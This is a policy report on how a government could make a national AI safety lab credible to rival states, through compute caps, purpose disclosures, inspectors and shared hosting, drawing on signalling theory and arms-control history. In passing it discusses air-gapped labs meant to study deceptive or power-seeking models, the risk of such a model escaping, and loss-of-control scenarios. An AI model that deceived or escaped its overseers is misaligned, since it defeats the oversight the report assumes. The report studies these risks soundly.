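# How a state could reassure rivals about a national AI safety lab: declared limits, published purposes, foreign observers and shared hosting

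## What a national AI safety lab is, and what a rival would need to be reassured about

A national AI safety lab is a laboratory that a government runs or funds to study how to make artificial intelligence safe. Most government bodies in the field only test what private companies build, but the labs discussed here also train their own advanced AI models. This creates trouble with rivals because, from abroad, such a lab looks much like a national effort to get ahead in AI, with a large guarded data centre, scarce chips, and leading researchers on the government payroll.

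An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called its weights. Training adjusts those numbers using huge quantities of text and other data until the model performs well. The usual measure of a training run's size is its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). More compute tends to give a more capable model, though better algorithms and better data help too. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability reached so far. After training, the weights are a file, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model or train it further for a different job.

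The rest of this report uses one invented lab as an example. The lab owns 50,000 AI chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second. No lab keeps its chips at peak speed, and this one gets 40% of it, so its chips together perform 50,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 2 × 10^19 operations per second.

### Why a government would want one

Samuel Hammond's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), a post for the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, proposed that the US government build its own data centres under the highest security. They would have an "air gap", meaning no connection to outside networks, so that a dangerous model could not escape onto the internet. There the government would pay for models "far more powerful than what is currently economical" for companies. No product would repay the cost of such models, so companies don't build them, but a state can build them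 and learn what they can do years before they make commercial sense. Researchers would look for deceptive or power-seeking behaviour while the model was still isolated. In some experiments they would deliberately train models to be bad, which Hammond thought too risky for a private body.

He did not think the cost would be prohibitive. The highest estimate he gave for training GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, was $200 million, compared with $24 billion in 2023 dollars for the original Manhattan Project, and he thought several billion dollars would give an early look at what was coming. Those figures are now dated. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, cites forecasts that by 2030 developers could train models with 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, so a government that wants to stay ahead of the companies would have to expand its own compute quickly.

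A second reason, which Hammond did not give, is that a lab that trains its own models can study them even if another government asks companies not to share theirs. Britain's AI Security Institute, a research organisation inside the UK government, depends on companies for early access to the models it tests. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which relays an account in the Telegraph, reports that in October 2026 the Trump administration dropped a request that OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers not share new models with the institute before release.

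No government appears to run such a lab at the end of 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute comes nearest. It has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing, and it does its own research on how reliably AI systems behave as intended, but its account of its work mentions no frontier model of its own. The American counterpart is CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, in the Commerce Department. It also works on evaluation, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced its November 2026 request for public comment on a draft on that subject. The Genesis Mission, the US government's AI-for-science programme, has a different stated aim. Public descriptions like these would not reveal a secret lab, in these countries or any other.

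### Why the stated purpose does not settle the matter

If the government behind the invented lab announced that its 50,000 chips were for safety research, and meant it, that would settle very few of a rival's concerns. The same chips could train a model to write cyberweapons. Staff who can find deception in a frontier model mostly know how to build a frontier model too. And somebody has to make a very capable model before anyone can study what it does, after which its weights sit in a government building.

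*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), the proceedings of a workshop hosted by OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, treats work on a model's performance and work on its safety as separate streams. Parties can then cooperate on safety while holding back what improves performance. That fairly describes a lab that borrows its models, but a lab that trains its own does both kinds of work itself.

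Hammond's essay would worry a rival government. Besides the safety work, he wanted a platform on which the government could train models for its own needs. He praised the Manhattan Project for trying to master atomic weapons rather than slow them down. He also accepted that the biggest training runs might lead directly to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and preferred that this happen under controlled conditions. His central claim is that the research needs models beyond what anyone else would pay for. A rival fears such models most, so the more closely a lab fits his rationale, the more it looks like a bid for the lead in AI.

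A rival will also read whatever else the same government publishes. The US government's website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* opens with "America is in a race for Super Intelligence" and adds that the country intends to win. Hastings-Woodhouse recounts that in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race to artificial general intelligence. An American safety lab would have to explain its purpose to rivals who had read such statements.

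### What a doubting rival might do

It might wreck the project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argued that states will threaten to do so, and that the means are already at hand. (Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.)

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state that alone possessed superintelligence could invent weapons faster than anyone could answer them, perhaps including ways round a nuclear deterrent, which would leave its rivals at its mercy. If the state lost control of what it had built, its rivals would also be in danger. Because either outcome threatens their survival, they have reason to act before the project reaches its goal. They could start with spying and escalate to covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run or making chips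 fail more often. They could then move to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, then physical attacks on the same targets, then wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

A rival could be quite sure that the lab's owners are honest and still fear that they will lose control of the dangerous models they train on purpose. Hendrycks and colleagues also single out a government "Manhattan Project" as a provocation. They argue that satellites would spot it easily, that it would be vulnerable to attack, and that China would not wait passively. They had in mind a project that openly seeks a monopoly on superintelligence, so a safety lab with similar facilities would have to show that it has a different aim.

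This is why they call for transparency into data centres, so that states can tell destabilising projects from acceptable ones, partly through inspection. They compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which unarmed observation flights showed that neither side was hiding missile deployments. They also suggest AI inspectors that would read a facility's code on site and report only whether it was creating new destabilising models. They concede that this is speculative.

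Critics have mostly questioned how well rivals can see a state's progress. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, pointed out that chips, compute and data centres are poor guides to progress when a new algorithm can matter as much. His example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised senior US policymakers in January 2025 and had needed far less infrastructure than its American competitors. A state might see a rival stockpile chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence, and attack. It might also miss a new model design altogether. Arnold also doubted that more spying would help, because an agent who monitors a rival's work can also steal it.

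*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), found the argument circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to win access for inspectors, but a state cannot use the threat until it can tell that a rival has crossed a line, which requires inspectors. MIRI also doubted that sabotage does more than delay a project, since a developer can restart from the last good copy of the model.

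Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answered that poor visibility is a problem in any race to superintelligence, whatever the standoff is called, and a reason to want verification. The two camps are closer on this point than their tone suggests. For the owner of a real safety lab, the main error to worry about is a false alarm, the one case in which the watched state has every reason to help its rival see. Volunteering access also avoids MIRI's circle, since nobody has to threaten anyone to get it. It does not solve Arnold's problem with algorithms, which counting chips cannot reveal.

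Nobody knows how likely sabotage is. In April 2025 MIRI was still asking why states had not begun it, apart from export controls. Reassurance matters even if sabotage is unlikely, because a rival that distrusts the lab can speed up its own programme, which would be a failure for a lab meant to reduce the dangers of AI.

### Size, purpose and control

A rival's suspicion is really three separate doubts, and evidence that settles one can leave the others where they were.

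Of the things a rival might doubt, the scale of the lab's training is the most physical. Chips take up space, draw power and need time to run, so an outsider has something to measure.

It is harder to reassure a rival about what the training is for, because that depends partly on people's intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja write that Russia would not "take solace in American assurances" that the United States would use superintelligence only for peaceful ends. But they are discussing a technology that could decide everything at once. Rivals may be more willing to listen to a lab that stays well short of it, so good evidence about size also makes a claim about purpose easier to believe.

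A rival would also need to be reassured about who will control the model once it is built. A ministry of science may train it, and a ministry of defence may later ask for the weights. A new government may abandon the old one's promises. Thieves may steal the weights, and Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND study which found that companies may be unable to protect them from determined states without government help. The model may also change after foreign observers leave, since, as MIRI notes, developers can extend a model's abilities considerably once the main training is over. Control can also shift with little outward sign. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) carried an Associated Press story that an office of the White House had been getting informal reports from officials at CAISSI, an independent division of the Commerce Department. A foreign government would struggle to detect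 such an arrangement because it relies mostly on the organisation chart, which informal reporting doesn't change.

### Confidence-building measures, and how they differ from arms control

A confidence-building measure is a step, usually voluntary and without enforcement, by which a state makes its activities more open or predictable to a rival. The standard UN definition covers "planned procedures to prevent hostilities, to avert escalation, to reduce military tension" and to build trust. Puscas's 2024 study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, traces the term to the Cold War. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, 35 states agreed to exchange information about major military activities, announce them in advance and invite observers, all voluntarily. Later agreements went further, such as the Vienna Document of 1990,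 which included on-site inspections.

An arms control treaty binds its parties to limits on weapons or forces, and often sets up ways to detect and respond to breaches. Confidence-building measures are less demanding. Shoker and colleagues write that they involve fewer parties, put less national credibility at risk, and can start small and be revised as the technology changes. They also note that such measures are easier to abandon, and a rival will recognize this too. Some confidence-building measures do set limits, such as the cap in the 1999 Vienna Document on how many exercises with more than 40,000 troops a state may hold within three years, but states have agreed to limits less often than to openness. Voluntary practices also become harder to abandon over time. Puscas reports stern political reactions when states abruptly dropped long-standing ones.

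A declaration is a state's own statement about its activities, which others may or may not be able to check. Verification means that another party checks the declaration against evidence the declaring state does not fully control. Declarations alone have a patchy record. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, states fill in forms about their laboratories and biological defence programmes, similar to those an AI safety lab might file. Puscas describes the returns as scant and inconsistent, and some are wrong only because national agencies failed to coordinate. Shoker and colleagues see a similar weakness in system cards, the documents in which AI developers describe a model's uses, limits and test results. Outsiders have trouble confirming them, and an adversary may have reasons to exaggerate or understate what its model can do.

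Both studies propose measures for AI, but neither was written with a state lab in mind. The 2023 workshop's list includes crisis hotlines, incident sharing, system cards, marks that identify AI-generated content, joint exercises, joint attempts to make models misbehave, and shared datasets and evaluations. Shoker and colleagues assumed that most developers would be private. The UNIDIR list focuses more on military uses, including legal reviews of AI weapons, talks between armed forces, and a code of conduct for autonomous weapons. Its most relevant suggestion here is that states fund civilian research on AI safety. Neither list covers how much a government may train, what it should disclose about the purpose, or who should hold the weights.

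Older fields offer better precedents. The UN's repository of military measures, which Puscas summarises, includes joint research centres and invitations to observe new weapon systems. Both ideas also apply to an AI lab. The four measures below adapt such precedents to the invented lab.

| Measure | What the lab's government would do | Doubt it mainly addresses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute cap | Declare an upper limit of 10^26 FLOP for any training run | Size |
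| Published purposes | State what each run is for and report what came of it | Purpose |
| Foreign observers | Let outside experts visit and check agreed points | Size and purpose |
| Joint or allied hosting | Share the running of the lab with allies, neutral states or the rival | Control |

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to notify the US government of training runs above 10^26 operations, until the order was reversed in January 2025, as Hastings-Woodhouse recounts. At 2 × 10^19 operations per second, the invented lab would reach that threshold in 5 million seconds, or about 58 days. If the same chips worked on a single model for a year, they would perform about 6.3 × 10^26 operations, more than six times the lab's declared limit of 10^26. A rival that can count the chips but cannot verify the declared limit has to plan for the larger number.

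## How to judge whether a reassurance is believable

A government can promise in a press release that its lab will never train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. It would issue the same release whether it meant to keep the promise or break it, so a rival learns almost nothing from it. Political scientists call such statements cheap talk. To be believed, the government has to send a costly signal, which is an action that would burden a government with hostile aims much more than a sincere one.

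Here, a hostile lab is one whose government uses safety research as cover for seeking AI-based weapons or a decisive lead in AI. A peaceful lab does what its government says it does.

### Costs that tell two governments apart

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, the political scientist James Fearon (1997) described two ways for leaders to make their intentions believable. They can tie their own hands, by arranging to suffer later if they break their word, for instance because voters will punish them. Or they can sink costs, by accepting a loss at once, as when a government mobilises troops. Both methods are open to a leader who threatens war and wants to look willing to fight, and to the lab's government, which wants to look unwilling.

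A reassurance is believable only if it would burden a hostile government more than a sincere one. Spending $5 billion on a safety lab could fail this test, since a hostile government would gladly spend as much for the same chips.

The main result of *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) is that trustworthy states that mistrust each other can reassure each other if they will take bigger risks for cooperation than untrustworthy states will. A conciliatory step is risky because the other side may take advantage of it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lasting understanding with the rival is worth 10 to a peaceful government and 4 to a hostile one. Measured on the same scale, both would accept a risk of 2 to get it, and neither would accept a risk of 12. Only the peaceful government would accept a risk of 6, so if a government takes a step that risky, the rival can infer that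 it is peaceful.

Scholars disagree about how often a state can convincingly reassure its rivals without taking too great a risk. Yoder and Haynes (2020) describe two schools of thought. One holds that states must always assume the worst about each other. The other holds that a well-meaning state can always find a signal that requires enough sacrifice to be convincing but is still safe enough to send. They add that there has been little empirical work on how states reassure each other, so the theory is better developed than the evidence for it.

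In 2023 Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied the theory to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They point out that private companies lead much of the innovation in AI and may have different motives from their home governments. A state lab mostly avoids that problem because the government that makes the promise also runs the lab. CSET also warns that signals can confuse some audiences, and recommends rehearsing them in table-top exercises with allies and competitors.

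In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They consider four kinds of cost, which the examples below apply to the invented lab.

| Kind of cost | When the government pays | Example for the lab |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A law that makes exceeding the limit a crime |
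| Sunk cost | At once, whatever it does later | Building offices for foreign observers |
| Instalment cost | Over time, whatever it does later | Paying for inspections every year |
| Reducible cost | At once, with some of it back if it keeps its word | A deposit held abroad and returned while the limit holds |

Patell and Guest doubt that sunk and instalment costs would work for very powerful AI, because the invented values of 10 and 4 could then be reversed. A state that hopes to dominate its rivals gains more than a peaceful state from being left alone until it can do so, so it would pay any fee that a peaceful state would pay, and then wait. Tying hands and reducible costs work better in principle, because they change what the state loses by cheating. But the loss has to exceed the gain, and a deposit that looks enormous today might look trivial to a country whose economy AI had transformed.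 Patell and Guest call this the power-shift problem. They also describe a type-shift problem, where a government may be sincere when it signals but later change its mind or lose office.

Patell and Guest deliberately chose a hard case, asking whether a state would hold back after it had gained overwhelming power. They set aside measures that would stop it gaining that power, such as a limit on training compute. If such a limit holds, the rival doesn't need to guess how the lab's government would behave with a decisive advantage, because the lab will not have produced one. A rival may also doubt that such an advantage is possible. Patell and Guest think this uncertainty makes reassurance easier, since a state may only need to lower its rival's fear below the level at which the rival would attack.

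### How far a signal should move a doubtful rival

Suppose a rival thinks the lab is equally likely to be peaceful or hostile, and the lab's government declares that it exists only for safety research. If 95% of peaceful labs and 90% of hostile ones would make this declaration, then out of 100 labs of each kind, 95 peaceful and 90 hostile ones would make it. Since 90 of those 185 labs are hostile, the declaration should lower the rival's estimate that the lab is hostile from 50% to about 49%.

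Now suppose the government accepts a stronger measure that 80% of peaceful labs would accept but only 20% of hostile ones would. Out of the same 200 labs, 100 would accept, and 20 of those are hostile, so the rival's suspicion should fall from 50% to 20%.

This is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds. The rival multiplies its starting odds that the lab is hostile by the share of hostile labs that would take the step, divided by the share of peaceful labs that would. Here that is 1 × 0.2/0.8, or odds of 1 to 4, which is a 20% probability. A very suspicious rival will still be suspicious after one good measure. If it starts at 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, the same measure lowers the odds to 9 to 4, or 69%.

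The same sums show what the rival should conclude if the lab's government says no.

| What the lab's government does | Peaceful labs (of 100) | Hostile labs (of 100) | Chance that this lab is hostile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Makes the declaration | 95 | 90 | 49% |
| Declines to make it | 5 | 10 | 67% |
| Accepts the stronger measure | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| Refuses the stronger measure | 20 | 80 | 80% |

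If a measure is strong enough to reassure rivals, a government's refusal to adopt it can alarm them. One in five of the labs that refuse is peaceful, but a rival cannot tell which ones. The lab's government should therefore find out which measures it can accept before it raises any in public.

Refusal is weaker evidence of hostility when a measure is harder on honest labs. Suppose only 40% of peaceful labs and 10% of hostile ones would accept a more burdensome measure. If a lab accepts, the rival's estimate of the chance that it is hostile still falls to 20%, because peaceful labs are still four times as likely to accept as hostile ones. If the lab refuses, the estimate is now 60% instead of 80%, because most peaceful labs would refuse too.

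Nobody has figures like these for real labs, and the ones that matter are the rival's own estimates, which past quarrels will influence. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, RAND, 2025), Karl Mueller warns that reputations change slowly and that foreign audiences can nearly always find something to confirm their suspicions. The arithmetic is still useful because it requires anyone who proposes a measure to say how many hostile labs would accept it.

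Whether a 20% chance of hostility is low enough to deter sabotage depends on what the rival thinks is at stake. If sabotage would reliably stop the lab, the rival gains from it whenever the chance of hostility exceeds the rival's loss from carrying out the sabotage divided by its loss from a hostile lab. If the second loss is four times the first, the threshold is 25%, and the measure has made sabotage a bad idea. If it is ten times the first, the threshold is 10%, and the lab's government has to do more to reassure the rival.

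### Measures that share a weakness

If a second measure separates the two kinds of lab as well as the first, and does so independently, the odds fall from 1:4 to 1:16, and the rival's suspicion falls to 6%.

Reassurance measures are usually not independent. Suppose the first measure is a compute limit, checked at the lab's declared data centre. The hostile labs that accept it probably have some way around it, such as a second data centre that the rival doesn't know about. If the second measure is a team of foreign observers at the declared site, these labs will accept that too, because the observers will be in the wrong place. Suppose 80 peaceful labs and 20 hostile ones accepted the limit, and 95% of the peaceful ones and 90% of the hostile ones also accept observers. That leaves 76 peaceful labs and 18 hostile ones, so the rival's suspicion falls only from 20% to about 19%. Treating the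 measures as independent and multiplying would have given a fall of 14 points.

Patell and Guest note that a rival would need to believe both that the AI systems it knows about are harmless and that there are no capable systems it doesn't know about. More openness at the declared site helps only with the first. The second may require tracking large amounts of computing across the whole country, and a modest amount of such tracking could reassure the rival more than another team of visitors to the declared site.

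### Why an honest government might refuse

Iraq before 2003 shows what can happen when a rival misreads a refusal to cooperate with inspectors. Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended, and it had no such weapons left by 2003. Yet it kept obstructing the inspectors who could have confirmed this. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) traces most of the obstruction to two kinds of site, the presidential palaces and the facilities of the Special Security Office. The palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, but Saddam Hussein also lived in them, and the Office responsible for hiding the weapons programmes also protected his life. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, and the United States was backing attempts to overthrow him. On captured tapes, he and his officials discuss whether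 the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

Senior officials in Washington took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. They underestimated how many governments with nothing to hide would have refused. Coe and Vaynman believe that without this problem Iraq would have opened up and the war would not have happened. That may be too simple, because by their own account Washington was also trying to bring the regime down, though largely because of the weapons. A rival with that aim may not be looking for reassurance.

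Their general argument is that monitoring has to satisfy two requirements at once. It must catch cheating often enough to deter it, and it must not teach the monitoring side so much that it would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. The first requirement, leaving out the discount their model applies to future gains, is

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitors detect it. G is what the cheater gains by succeeding, k is what the attempt costs, and S is the largest reward the other party can offer for keeping the deal. The left side is the cheater's expected loss, and the right side is its expected gain.

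With λ = 0.2, S = 4, k = 0.4 and G = 10, monitors need a 25% chance of catching an attempt. If the prize doubles to G = 20, they need an 88% chance. A rival will therefore want far closer inspection of an AI lab as its models approach a capability that could be decisive.

The second requirement sets a ceiling on τ. With more access, visitors may learn where a site is vulnerable or what else the state can do. If the ceiling is below the level needed to deter cheating, the two sides can't agree on any amount of monitoring. If inspections revealed only whether the state was complying, the two sides could always find a level that worked, however strong the temptation to cheat.

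History gives this some support. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could easily see it in the yard. They failed to agree on limits for armies and air forces, because those limits would have needed inspectors. Britain's Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

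The 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles shows that limited inspections can be enough to reassure a rival. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually concluded that they could not accept such inspections either. They then proposed inspecting a single production plant, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but both governments accepted that limitation.

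### Applying the objection to AI training

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, think that AI is among the worst candidates for arms control. Their argument, which builds on their earlier research, depends on how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and on how widely the technology has spread through the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors need to look closely if the uses look alike, but a close look exposes many unrelated secrets if the technology is everywhere. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control.

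The United States and the Soviet Union tried to limit anti-satellite weapons in three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989, and failed each time. One difficulty was that a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. Efforts to limit nuclear technology have been more successful, even though reactors and bombs draw on the same materials, because the technology is concentrated in a few specialised plants. As Vaynman and Volpe point out, an inspector in a nuclear power station learns little about the host's conventional forces.

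AI training looks more like the spacecraft. To tell whether a training run was producing a chatbot or a tool for planning air strikes, an inspector would need to see code, data and methods that the lab's government has good reason to keep secret. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that attempts to control AI itself will fail, and that states should focus on keeping military AI systems visibly different from civilian ones.

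In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, is less pessimistic about training compute, which he places somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology. Outsiders can see a large training cluster, but to check that a run stayed under a limit, a monitor might want to know how many chips there are, how they are connected and how busy they are. From this it could also learn how fast the country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are, and how a leading lab organises its work. Even bare summaries, collected over months, could reveal the rhythm of the lab's experiments. The lab's government also has to consider what a rival's future AI systems might infer from records it hands over today.

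For the invented lab, three kinds of loss seem most likely:

- **Theft.** Visitors who learn the layout, the staff and the security routine are better placed to steal the weights. For a lab that trains dangerous models on purpose, that could spread the very models it was meant to contain.
- **Sabotage.** The rival that might attack the lab is the one being reassured, and a saboteur who knows when a run began also knows when an interruption would waste the most work.
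- **Lost methods.** A rival might pick up training techniques that make its own models better, which would narrow the lead of the country that opened its doors.

Mueller puts the choice bluntly: a state cannot maximise both the protection that deters an attack and the vulnerability that reassures a rival.

The objection is strong against opening up AI in general, but weaker against opening one safety lab. How much an inspection reveals depends partly on what else is in the building, and the lab's government decides that. If it keeps military and intelligence work elsewhere, the lab becomes more like a nuclear plant and less like a spacecraft. Vaynman and Volpe themselves describe such choices. In the 1960s, American and Soviet long-range missiles and space rockets stood on similar launch sites. By the 1970s, the missiles were in underground silos and the space rockets still launched from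 above ground, so an observer could tell them apart. Separation would not protect the lab's weights or training methods, though. For those, Daley wants monitoring that keeps evidence of compliance apart from everything else and lets the inspected side check what the monitors have collected. He says it is still conjecture whether that would work against a determined state.

He also describes how the problem can reinforce itself. Fear of spying leads a state to restrict access, restricted access leaves doubt, and opponents of the deal at home use that doubt to demand more access, which revives the fear of spying. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt was tolerable, not the result of technical calculations. The treaty signed later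 that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors. The lab's government and its rival would do well to agree on how much doubt is acceptable before they argue about instruments.

### Who bears more of the burden

Equal openness can put one state at more risk than another. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be riskier for a state that controls its press and runs the relevant sites through its military, because visitors there will see more that outsiders didn't already know. During the Cold War, the United States thought its openness put it at a disadvantage, and so favoured inspections, while the Soviet Union resisted them. States may also want to keep their weaknesses secret, as the Admiralty's worry about its stocks shows.

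China has long made a similar argument about nuclear weapons. When it tested its first bomb in 1964, it promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and it doesn't publish how many it has. Its officials have argued that others can learn more from a state's policy on using its weapons than from the number it holds, and that the countries with the largest arsenals should be the first to become more transparent. Chinese scholars have added that a small force is safer when an attacker cannot be sure of its size.

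These positions concern warheads, and we can only guess whether Beijing would take the same line on data centres. The argument from weakness also loses force as the gap closes, and Vaynman and Volpe expected the United States and China to stay roughly level in AI. Still, if an American lab let outsiders in and asked for the same access in return, Beijing might think it was asking for more than it gave. A statement of peaceful intent alone from a Chinese lab would not reassure Washington at all.

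### The five questions

The rest of this report puts five questions to each measure.

1. **What would it cost a hostile lab?** The answer should compare that cost with what a peaceful lab would pay. If a hostile lab could accept the measure and carry on as before, the measure is little better than a declaration, however much money it takes.
2. **Who can check it?** The rival may be able to check for itself, or it may have to rely on a third party or on the lab's own government. A third party helps only if both sides trust it to report what it finds and to keep other secrets safe. Iraq had reason to doubt the second.
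3. **What does it reveal?** This covers everything a rival could learn beyond the point at issue, including what it could work out later by combining records. It also determines how much a refusal should count against the lab.
4. **How soon would a breach show?** The relevant comparison is with breakout time, which is how long a state would need, from the decision to break a limit, to gain what the limit was meant to deny it. At full speed, the invented lab performs about 5 × 10^25 operations in 30 days, half its limit for a single run. In six months it performs about 3 × 10^26, three times the limit. A monthly check could therefore catch a forbidden run before it crossed the line, but a check every six months might come after the lab had finished the model and copied the weights.
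5. **What happens when it ends?** Some endings give a warning, as when a government sends observers home. Others may pass unnoticed, as when it quietly stops updating a declaration. What the rival has learned stays learned, and the lab still has its chips and its trained models.

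## Setting and declaring a limit on training compute

The hypothetical lab's chips would reach the declared limit of 10^26 FLOP per run in about 58 days, and they could then keep running. A rival will therefore ask exactly what the government is counting, why it chose that limit, and whether the limit will be as meaningful in two years.

### What to limit

A limit on each run suits a lab that rivals suspect of trying to leap ahead with one very large model. It also lets the lab run as many smaller experiments as it likes. But the lab could get around the limit by splitting one model's training into several runs. If the limit were 10^26 operations, the lab could train a model up to that point, save the weights, and start a "new" run from them. Six such runs in a year would put 6 × 10^26 operations into one model without breaking the promise. The declaration should instead limit the total operations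 that have gone into a model, including those spent on any earlier model it started from.

An annual limit covers all of the lab's training and experiments. The chips can perform 6.3 × 10^26 operations a year, and the government might promise to use only 2 × 10^26 of them for this work. That would reassure a rival who worries, reasonably, about what the lab could learn from hundreds of medium-sized runs. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula in which the speed of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. By this formula, if the lab cut its research compute from 6.3 × 10^26 to 2 × 10^26 operations a year and kept its staff, it would progress at about 60% of its former speed. The formula describes a company trying to improve its AI, but safety research would probably slow too, because safety researchers also need compute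 to test their ideas. An annual limit needs a limit per model as well, since a run that spanned two calendar years could otherwise use both years' allowances.

The government could also limit the number of chips it installs, which is the only choice here that lengthens breakout time. With 7,900 chips instead of 50,000, the lab would need a year to perform 10^26 operations. This limit would also restrict researchers the most, because they would have to share those chips for everything, including tests on finished models.

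The government should state the chips' total peak speed, because a chip count would soon mislead as newer chips get faster. It should also state the number format, since Nvidia's H100, for example, performs roughly 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit ones. A cautious rival will not rely on the 40% figure. If the lab somehow ran its chips at full peak speed, it would reach 10^26 operations in 23 days.

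In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies limit the share of their compute that goes to making AI more capable. In their example, the share falls from 66% to 20%. They concede that ordinary company logs could not prove compliance to a suspicious outsider, though they think tougher auditing could reduce the error to about 6%. The proposal suits a company better than a safety lab. When a lab trains a dangerous model to study it, the same operations serve both safety and capability, so a rival would dispute how the lab classified them.

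### What counts towards the limit

Developers train a modern model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a large body of text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and a scoring system rewards successful attempts.

A limit that covered only pretraining would miss much of what makes models more capable. Researchers judge pretraining by its loss, a measure of how badly the raw model predicts text it has not seen. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that, on OpenAI's own figures, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 hardly differ in loss although almost three years separate them. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came after pretraining. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement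 learning.

A limit on training compute has to count reinforcement learning, and it needs careful wording to do so. Much of the work in reinforcement learning is the model generating attempts, which looks like ordinary use on the chips, so a lab could record it as testing. Synthetic data, which is text one model writes for another to train on, raises the same problem. A sensible rule is to count every operation that changes a model's weights or produces training material, whatever the lab calls it.

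Distillation is harder to handle because a small "student" model, trained on the answers of a larger "teacher", can gain much of the teacher's ability with much less compute. If a company used 9 × 10^26 operations to train the teacher and the lab used 10^25 to train the student, the lab's declared figure would badly understate what the student can do. Further training of another developer's model has the same effect more directly, because the lab starts with that model's weights.

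A strict rule would add the operations spent on the teacher or original model to the lab's own. This would assure the rival that the lab couldn't get around the limit by building on outside models. But it could also cripple the lab's research by preventing researchers from studying how further training changes the behaviour of a company's best model. That is some of the most useful safety work the lab could do, and it needs little compute. The government could make an exception for models on a declared list and allow up to 10^24 operations of further training on each, which would take the lab about 14 hours. That might also be enough to make a strong model better at hacking, so the exception would weaken the reassurance somewhat, though the rival would still know which outside models the lab holds.

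### How high to set it

| Limit (FLOP) | Time the invented lab needs | What else lies at this level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^22 | 8 minutes | Monitoring starts under one proposed treaty |
| 10^24 | 14 hours | Two proposed treaties ban larger runs |
| 10^25 | 6 days | Anthropic's suggested threshold for regulation |
| 10^26 | 58 days | Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less |
| 9 × 10^26 | 17 months | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra |

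The last row uses a New York Times estimate. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports it as nearly an octillion (10^27) calculations, about fifty million times the 18 quintillion used to train GPT-1 in 2018. Fifty million times 18 quintillion is 9 × 10^26. The invented lab's limit looks modest by comparison, at about a ninth of the largest training run with a published estimate.

The comparison with Anthropic is much less comfortable. In December 2026 its co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026, a Chinese technology news report). The figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, according to backslashN in the discussion thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Another commenter there adds that the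 company's largest models may still have used more.

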